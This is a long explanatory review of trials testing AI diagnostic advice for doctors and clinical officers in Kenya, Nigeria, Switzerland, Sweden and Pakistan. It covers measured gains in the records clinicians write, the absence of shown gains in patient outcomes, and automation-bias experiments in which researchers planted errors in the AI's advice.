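On the diagnostic questions in that trial, the worst answers didn't improve with GPT-4. A quarter of the answers scored 29% or less with it, compared with 33% or less without it, while the cutoff for the top quarter rose from 67% to 83%. GPT-4 may have misled some doctors, or the doctors who did badly may have made little use of it. Each group had only about 75 answers, so the drop at the bottom could easily be chance, but a large improvement in the worst answers should have been visible.

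### Will the findings survive better models?

All of these models are older than the ones doctors use now. The first two trials used GPT-4. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by the Lahore group (Qazi, Ali and colleagues), used ChatGPT-5.1, according to its entry on DecenTrialz. Newer models have since replaced that one too.

The lag in publishing results matters a great deal because newer models can score much higher. epocrates reports a study in *Science* in which o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored a median of 89% on management cases, against 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without it. The two figures for doctors match the medians in the management trial, where GPT-4 alone averaged 44%. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* notes that o1-preview was already obsolete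 when the study came out.

On the 60 rheumatology cases, the newer ChatGPT-5 Thinking put the correct diagnosis first 27% of the time, compared with 40% for the older ChatGPT-4o. This difference may mean little, since the test used so few cases and a single prompt.

The arithmetic of second opinions helps separate findings that depend on the model from those that depend on the doctor. The doctor in the earlier example is right in 70% of cases alone and in 82% with an AI that is right in 85%. If the AI's accuracy rises to 97% and the doctor's habits don't change, the doctor's accuracy rises to 87%, but the gap between them widens from 3 points to 10.

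The Prof. Valmed result probably won't hold for a much stronger tool, because it came from an AI that was no more accurate than doctors with ordinary references. Doctors using a stronger AI should still be less accurate than the AI alone, and the gap should even grow, unless they accept good advice more readily. Novices should still gain more than experts, since they have more errors to correct. But experts should benefit more than they did. With the same habits, a doctor who is right 90% of the time gains about 1 percentage point from the weaker AI and 5 from the stronger one.

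Doctors' habits will probably change as the models improve, and how an AI presents its advice may change them too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the benefit of GPT-4's advice on radiology cases depended on the format of its explanation. If the doctor in the example learned to accept 90% of the stronger AI's good advice instead of 60%, accuracy would rise to about 96%. Nearly all of the gain would come from adopting the AI's answers, and the doctor would contribute by catching the few cases where the AI was wrong.

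A better model also can't make up for what the doctor leaves out. When GPT-4 worked alone in these trials, it received the full written case. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may type in much less, and a model that would score 97% on the full case might then suggest pneumonia too.

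## Does AI advice improve diagnosis for real patients?

In clinics, AI advice has clearly improved what clinicians write in their notes, but none of the main trials of diagnostic advice has shown that it makes patients healthier. In the one study where physicians examined the same patients themselves, an LLM's feedback did not improve the diagnoses.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who treats everything from colds to high blood pressure and has a three-year diploma and a year's internship instead of a medical degree.

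*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which is built into Penda's electronic record. Whenever the officer fills in one of the main boxes (complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o and gets a reply in about three seconds. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert means a possible danger to the patient and pops up on the screen. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

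NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The AI tool's yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version doesn't depend on the officer suspecting a mistake, a skill that courses on bias have had so much trouble teaching.

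### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits and rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment.

After a month of getting used to the tool, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, or one fewer error for every 18 visits.

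The 35% error rate is far higher than the 4% that general practitioners found in English practices, partly because the standard was stricter. Raters could mark a diagnosis down for omitting a second condition, such as anaemia. They also agreed poorly about which visits contained a diagnostic error; their agreement score was 0.23, where 1 is perfect. But they didn't know which officers had the AI, so their disagreements should have obscured the difference between the groups rather than created it.

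In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by only 6%, which could have been due to chance. Officers were leaving red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the control group, where the AI ran without showing its alerts. Penda then coached the officers and told each of them how they compared with colleagues. Their rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. The 16% reduction is therefore the combined effect of the AI and Penda's efforts to get officers to act on its alerts.

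Officers with the AI also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first alert of any type was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the control group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning from the tool. That may be right, but officers may also have been learning to write notes that the software wouldn't flag.

Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients are also poor judges of whether their treatment was right. Those given medicines that the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who were not (7.9% against 12.3%).

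OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### A trial that counted treatment failures

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a more rigorous test of patient outcomes, a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues titled *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had a treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis.

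Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

NPR reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment. This reversal is odd, but it probably happened because the clinics' patients were unevenly split between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, so if patients there tended to do worse, the AI would look worse than it was. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment should be treated with caution.

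In the same trial, the family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records. The odds of a better rating were 1.7 times as high with the AI for both the diagnosis (interval 1.3 to 2.4) and the treatment plan (1.3 to 2.3).

The trial may have understated the effect of the AI. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, mostly at the same clinics. Some control officers had therefore probably used AI Consult for weeks and may have kept some of what they learned. Officers from both groups also worked side by side and could talk about their patients.

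### How can decisions improve and outcomes stay the same?

Treatment failures were rare, and Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall by half, from 2% to 1%. A 16% reduction in diagnostic errors is unlikely to have that large an effect. If half of all treatment failures resulted from a wrong diagnosis, and the AI prevented 16% of those, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.84%. A trial would need about 115,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people.

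Many patients also recover whatever the diagnosis. About 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection. If an officer diagnoses a bacterial infection in a child with a cold and prescribes an antibiotic, both the diagnosis and the treatment are wrong, but the child will probably be well within 14 days. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Other errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, rarely cause harm until long after the 14 days.

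A few important cases are too rare to show up in an average. In the 2025 study, a young adult in the control group died after a visit for chest pain and a racing heart. The AI, whose alerts were not shown to clinicians in that group, had raised several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant in the AI group also died. The AI had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw the alert.

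Officers often didn't act on good advice. The family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was not justified in 72% of cases. Officers often underused the advice even after months of experience with the tool at Penda.

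These explanations all assume that the decisions improved. But the reviewers in both Penda studies didn't see the patients, and they graded notes that the AI had helped to write. It prompted officers for missing details, and the software in the trial let them copy its suggestions into the record. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the AI and 490 without. An officer who asks about recent surgery but doesn't write down the answer looks careless to a reviewer. If an alert prompts the officer to write it down, the rating goes up, though the patient has received the same care.

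Two details of the 2025 study fit this suspicion. The biggest reduction in errors, 32%, was in history-taking, where the rating depends most on what the officer wrote down. Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models grade the visits, and both models' ratings showed a larger fall in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' ratings did. They acknowledge that notes written with an LLM's feedback may get better ratings from an LLM grader.

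Better notes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because officers with the AI were also less likely to prescribe the wrong medicine. A prescription is something the officer did, though a reviewer still needs the note to judge whether it was right.

### Physicians who examined the same patients

One way to check whether AI advice improves diagnosis is to have someone else examine the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

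Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment, so the LLM's advice never affected care. Patients with relevant symptoms were also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. Once the results were in, the physician rated the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

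After receiving the LLM's feedback, the workers changed the diagnosis for 41% of patients, the tests for 33% and the prescriptions for 54%. In 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who rated the plans saw very little improvement. Their ratings cover only about 450 later patients, because a software fault had fixed the order of the plans in the first weeks.

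| Physician's judgement of the plan | Before LLM feedback | After |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis was missing | 43% | 43% |
| A diagnosis was wrong or unnecessary | 19% | 19% |
| A medicine was missing | 38% | 36% |
| A medicine was wrong or unnecessary | 21% | 21% |
| Care instructions were missing | 41% | 39% |
| The plan contained any error | 64% | 63% |

Only the small reductions in missing medicines and missing instructions were statistically significant. The workers also ordered slightly more tests that the physicians considered useless.

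The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, were no better. After the feedback, workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, of which one was positive. About 11% of the patients eligible for that test had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. Workers also dropped 31 malaria tests. Thirty would have been negative, so dropping them saved money, but one would have been positive. In that case, the LLM's feedback was to make sure the malaria test was positive before treating, but the worker dropped the test and kept the drug.

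The study doesn't establish whether the LLM's feedback would have helped patients if the workers had been treating them. The physicians estimated how much healthy life the patient would have lost under each plan compared with the physicians' own. The average loss was about 1,020 hours, or six weeks, before the feedback and roughly 150 hours less after it, but the margin of error for that change runs from 840 hours less to 545 hours more. The LLM may have prevented some of the most harmful plans, which would be valuable, but the evidence is weak enough that this could be chance.

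Part of the problem was the advice. The LLM suggested nearly four changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. The workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They followed about 37% of the suggestions that brought them closer to the physician's plan and 34% of those that took them further away (*r* and *s* in the formula for second opinions). The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since physicians make mistakes too, but workers who could recognise good advice should have shown a bigger gap between the two rates.

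Missing information explains little of this. Abaluck and colleagues later gave the LLM the physician's description of each patient's symptoms and examination, and the worker's original plan. Its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan. A newer model might give better advice from the same facts.

The study also compared ratings by the physicians who had met the patients with ratings by academic doctors who had only read the written records. Both groups rated both plans for 59 patients, chosen because the physicians had rated the first plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The feedback cut the share of plans with any error by 16 percentage points in the academic doctors' ratings and by 4 points, which could be chance, in the physicians' ratings.

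Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM had recommended more treatment. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks. The physicians who examined the patients may have known that a patient had come about something else and wouldn't take the tablets. Either way, doctors reading the notes can find a large improvement even when those who examined the patient find almost none, which makes the Penda ratings harder to take at face value.

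### A diagnosis program in Swiss emergency departments

Isabel Pro is an older kind of program, not an LLM. The doctor types in the patient's symptoms and signs, and it returns a list of possible diagnoses, which in principle is a good remedy for premature closure.

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, a trial known as DDX-BRO. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without the diagnostic program Isabel Pro. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, fainting, unexplained fever or vague complaints such as weakness, all of which are difficult to diagnose. Nurses reminded doctors to use the program straight after examining each patient, and the doctors used it for 519 of the 559 patients in the Isabel Pro periods.

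The main outcome was whether within 14 days the patient died, needed unplanned care, moved unexpectedly to intensive care or received a different diagnosis. This happened to 18% of patients in both groups. The diagnosis changed for 7% of patients with Isabel Pro and 9% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but a useful benefit is still possible, because the confidence interval for the odds of a changed diagnosis runs from 53% lower to 13% higher with Isabel Pro.

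Isabel Pro had done well in studies of written cases. Hautz and colleagues point out that a doctor reading a written case can only go wrong by reasoning badly, and a list of diagnoses can correct some of those errors. In an emergency department, doctors also make mistakes because they are interrupted, are looking after several patients at once, or never collected the important fact. The residents in this trial discussed every patient with a senior doctor, so they already had a second opinion. A program like this might help more where a doctor works alone.

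### Using AI to decide how many people read a scan

The most successful large trial of AI in diagnosis used it differently. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, a breast X-ray used to screen for cancer. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

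Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which screening didn't find but which were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the AI system was no more than 20% worse, and it succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction in later cancers, but chance could explain a difference of that size.

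The evidence that radiologists found more cancers with the AI is stronger. Screening with the AI caught 81% of all cancers eventually diagnosed, compared with 74% without it, and the rate of false alarms was about the same. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with the AI.

In raw counts, screening found 76 more cancers with the AI than without it (338 versus 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without the AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

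MASAI avoids part of the problem that Penda had, because the AI's score automatically assigns a second reader to high-risk scans without anyone having to be persuaded. But the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the extra attention from the benefit of the advice.

Some narrow AI warnings to doctors have also worked. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI read their ECGs and warned the doctor about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Deaths were common enough for a trial of that size to detect a difference. The AI predicted risk, but the doctor still had to work out the cause, so the result is only weak evidence about diagnosis.

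*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes another trial, in which an AI checked ECGs for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Doctors who had the AI newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for doctors without it. The same review reports that using an AI to search existing medical records for signs of dementia did not increase diagnoses, but combining it with a patient questionnaire did. In these examples, the AI or the questionnaire gave doctors information they didn't already have. AI Consult and the Nigerian LLM could only review what the clinician had written, which may be why their effect on diagnosis is so hard to detect.

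### Did diagnosis itself get better?

Agweyu and colleagues also counted how often officers in the Penda trial diagnosed particular conditions. Officers with the AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they saw, and officers without it in 5.5%. For malnutrition in young children, the figures were 38% and 36%. Neither difference was significant. These counts don't show whether each diagnosis was correct, but both conditions are common and can be diagnosed from simple measurements, so an AI that checks every record should be good at catching them.

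The evidence on treatment is slightly better. Reviewers preferred the treatment plans of officers who had the AI, the Nigerian workers omitted fewer medicines, and patients in the AI group at Penda spent an average of 15 US cents less on antibiotics. The AI cost 4 cents per patient. However, about three quarters of the patients with a fever in each group received antibiotics.

The result for diagnosis depends on who is judging. Physicians who read the notes at Penda found about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors per 100 visits with AI Consult. In Nigeria, where the judges had examined the patients, the estimated change in the share of plans with a missing diagnosis was zero. The margin of error was about 2 percentage points, so the study was large enough to detect an improvement like the one at Penda. The two places also differed in staff, patients and how the AI gave its advice, so AI Consult may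 really have improved diagnosis where the other LLM did not.

Physicians could check this fairly easily by re-examining a few hundred of Penda's patients straight after their visits, without knowing which officers had the AI. This would cost far less than a trial with 139,000 people. Even a clear improvement would not show whether the AI had reduced the effect of any bias, because none of these studies compared patients likely to mislead a clinician with similar patients who were not.

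## What happens to the doctor's judgement when the AI is wrong?

Wrong AI advice can lead doctors to misdiagnose patients they would have diagnosed correctly on their own. In most experiments each wrong answer does a lot of harm, and it can also mislead doctors with AI training or long experience. The total harm is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the AI is wrong, and researchers usually make it wrong much more often than a good system would be.

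Researchers plant errors because natural ones are scarce. In the lung trial, the AI was wrong and the unaided pathologist was right in only 34 of 5,264 pairs of readings. Planting errors gives researchers enough of them to study and lets them choose which cases the AI gets wrong.

### A trial with planted errors

The Lahore group that found a large gain from GPT-4o also tested what happens when its advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, the doctors could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary reference sources, or both. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

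All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the flawed cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse as the day went on. A blood test found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI recommended a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and is usually fatal within a few years.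 It cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in the muscles, as evidence, but the case contained no such test.

ALS also causes weakness and trouble swallowing, so the suggestion isn't absurd. But ALS usually spares the eyelids, its symptoms don't come and go over a day, and it doesn't explain the antibodies. A doctor who knew these differences could have rejected the advice on medical grounds. Even without knowing them, a doctor could have checked the case for the electromyogram and found that it wasn't there.

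| | Accurate advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two rows are nearly the same result. According to MedPath, the best top diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative, correct finding or next step earned at most one. The reasoning score therefore depends much more on the final answer than the score in the first GPT-4 trial did. An earlier plan for the trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis no more than two points.

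These averages cover all six cases, but ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the flawed advice lowered the doctors' accuracy on the other three by about 29 points, or 37 using the adjusted figure. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors never saw the advice. If it had no effect on them, it lowered accuracy by 41 to 52 points among those who did consult ChatGPT.

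Haste is unlikely to explain the loss, as the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case. The trial was small, but the loss was well above the eight points it was designed to detect.

However, automation bias explains only part of this loss. The comparison group had accurate advice, so the doctors with flawed advice were both exposed to errors and deprived of help. If a doctor would have missed myasthenia gravis alone, and also misses it after reading that the patient has ALS, the doctor has lost only the correct answer that the AI might have supplied. The doctor in the earlier arithmetic, who is right 70% of the time alone, would be right in 88% of cases with correct advice and 49% with wrong advice. Of that 39-point gap, 21 points are harm from wrong advice and 18 are the missing benefit of correct advice. The split in the trial is unknown because no group worked without AI.

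### Does AI training protect doctors?

In the Lahore trial, 20 hours of teaching about an AI's weaknesses did not fully protect doctors from its errors. The trial doesn't show how much the teaching helped, or whether it helped at all, because every participant had taken the course.

A proper test would randomise both whether doctors take the course and whether they receive flawed advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* did not do both, and neither did the later trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested a behavioural nudge against automation bias on 72 trained doctors.

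Training doctors to catch an AI's mistakes might well have modest results, since they would have to remember the lesson in the middle of a case, as they do after a course on cognitive bias. But an AI's mistake is sometimes easier for doctors to catch than their own bias, because they can check whether a test the AI cites is in the notes. Drilling doctors in this check might work better than a general warning that LLMs can be wrong, though none of these trials compared the two.

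### Earlier studies with medical images

Doctors were following wrong advice from image-reading AI before LLMs came into wide use. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states on cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen. Some of the AI predictions the participants saw came from a model deliberately biased to make systematic errors.

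This study measured the clinicians' accuracy without AI, so it gives a better estimate of the harm. Seeing the biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from 73.0% to 61.7%.

One common proposal is to show clinicians why an AI reached its answer, so that they can spot bad reasons. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned half of the clinicians to see an explanation with each AI decision. The explanation marked the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. When the predictions were biased, clinicians who saw explanations were right 63.9% of the time, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. That is only 2.2 percentage points better than without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the markings were too hard to interpret, or the clinicians took being given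 an explanation as a sign that the AI had a good reason.

Another experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), compared radiologists with different levels of experience. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The participants believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

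| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best, but even they rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the advice was wrong. The columns compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so the difference between them again combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Choosing a BI-RADS category also involves some judgement, so advice may influence it more than it would a clear-cut finding. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings, which may be why they followed wrong advice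 more often.

Experience gave stronger protection in a 2025 study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On scans that the AI had falsely marked, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. These numbers are very small, and a further test could correct the readers' mistake of suspecting an aneurysm that wasn't there.

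An AI can also do harm by failing to mark an abnormality. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This resembles search satisficing, except that the doctor may stop looking because the AI has marked nothing. A missed abnormality could be a more dangerous error than a false mark, which at least draws the doctor's attention to something they can check.

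Expertise seems to help with written advice too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care physicians stayed just as accurate when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the bad advice more than the physicians did. The physicians' result is hard to reconcile with the Lahore trial. Their cases may have been easier, or they may have known more about the diseases. The second explanation would fit Mamede's experiments on residents' knowledge.

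### Separating automation bias from anchoring

A doctor who doesn't adopt an AI's wrong answer may still move part of the way towards it, which is anchoring. Researchers need a numerical task to measure anchoring as well as automation bias, because a doctor can't move part of the way towards a diagnosis such as ALS.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examines estimates of the percentage of cells in a tissue image that are tumour cells. Pathologists routinely make these estimates by eye and often disagree. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates 30% when the true figure is 15%, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong drug.

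Nearly all of the 28 participants were qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the tumour share in 20 images on their own, then again two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Rosbach and colleagues used predictions from a working AI instead of making up errors. The predictions were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

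An assessment counted as automation bias when the pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, but the AI's prediction and the pathologist's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review had found in other medical fields.

The percentage is a share of all assessments, not just those where the AI was wrong, so it depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. Calculated the same way, the lung trial's rate is 0.2%, even though its pathologists abandoned a correct answer in more than a third of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it. The 38 also include an unknown number of cases where the pathologist would have crossed the 25% line on a second look even without the AI.

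The AI led pathologists to correct a wrong assessment in 29 cases and to abandon a correct one in 38. Yet with the AI, the average error in their estimates fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. An AI can therefore improve a doctor's estimates overall and still cause slightly more mistakes than it corrects at the threshold that decides what happens to the patient.

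To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how much the final estimate depended on the pathologist's first estimate and how much on the AI's prediction:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's prediction

(The full equation also has a constant and an adjustment for each pathologist.) For example, a pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI prediction of 40% would end up at about 29%. If the true share was 20%, this moderate anchoring is enough to produce an error that counts as automation bias, even though the pathologist moved less than halfway towards the AI's prediction.

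Giving the AI almost half the weight can be reasonable. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually a good idea, and people tend to give advice too little weight, moving only about 30% of the way towards it on average. The 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. A pathologist who looked again without any AI would often correct a poor first estimate towards the truth, and therefore towards any AI prediction close to the truth. No group took a second look unaided, so the study can't separate the AI's influence from the effect of looking again.

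The better evidence of bias comes from the images where the AI was further from the truth than the pathologist had been. The pathologists gave the AI less weight on these images, so they must have had some idea that its prediction was poor, but they still moved towards it. The Dutch residents in Mamede's anchoring experiment similarly hesitated over misleading cases and then often got them wrong.

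Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the pathologist's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Automation bias occurred 19 times both with and without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues argue that it became more severe under time pressure, because the final estimates in those instances were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 points without it. But there were few instances and the errors varied widely, so chance could easily account for that difference. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy day, when a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult slide and less time on an easy one.

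Pathologists with more experience relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a total of 0.18 from under 5 years to over 15. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less. Relying less on the AI protects them from bad advice, but it would also make them benefit less from good advice. In the lung trial, where the AI was nearly always right, the lost benefit was the bigger problem.

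The surer pathologists felt about an AI-assisted estimate, the more they had relied on the AI. Their average confidence also rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 when they had its help. A doctor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when to check the AI's answer.

### Do doctors learn from an AI's mistakes?

Doctors who work with an AI for months see what happens to their patients, so they might gradually learn when not to trust it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested a simple version of this with 223 physicians in two online experiments.

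The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an experimental drug. They saw 60 invented patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

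In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct answer was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered whether they got the drug or not, so the correct answer was 0.

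| | Label: high sensitivity | Label: low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' decisions helped make the AI's labels look right. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would then have recovered. A physician who counted only recoveries would have concluded that the AI was correct, but the first group recovered more often only because more of them got the drug. The same could happen with a diagnosis. If an AI labels some patients as likely to have a clot, doctors will scan more of them and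 find more clots, even if the label is useless.

Still, the physicians' belief in the labels was less unreasonable than it sounds. Treated patients recovered at about the same rate in both groups, but with so few patients the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 30 points. That is too wide to rule out the 18-point difference in the physicians' ratings, so someone who began by trusting the AI had no decisive reason to stop. The physicians' judgement is harder to excuse in the second experiment. An average physician gave the drug to about 35 patients and withheld it from 25, which is enough evidence to reject the idea that it was highly effective.

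That second mistake probably had little to do with the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The effect of the labels may not be specific to AI either. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public without attributing the labels to an AI. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI didn't predict how much the labels influenced them.

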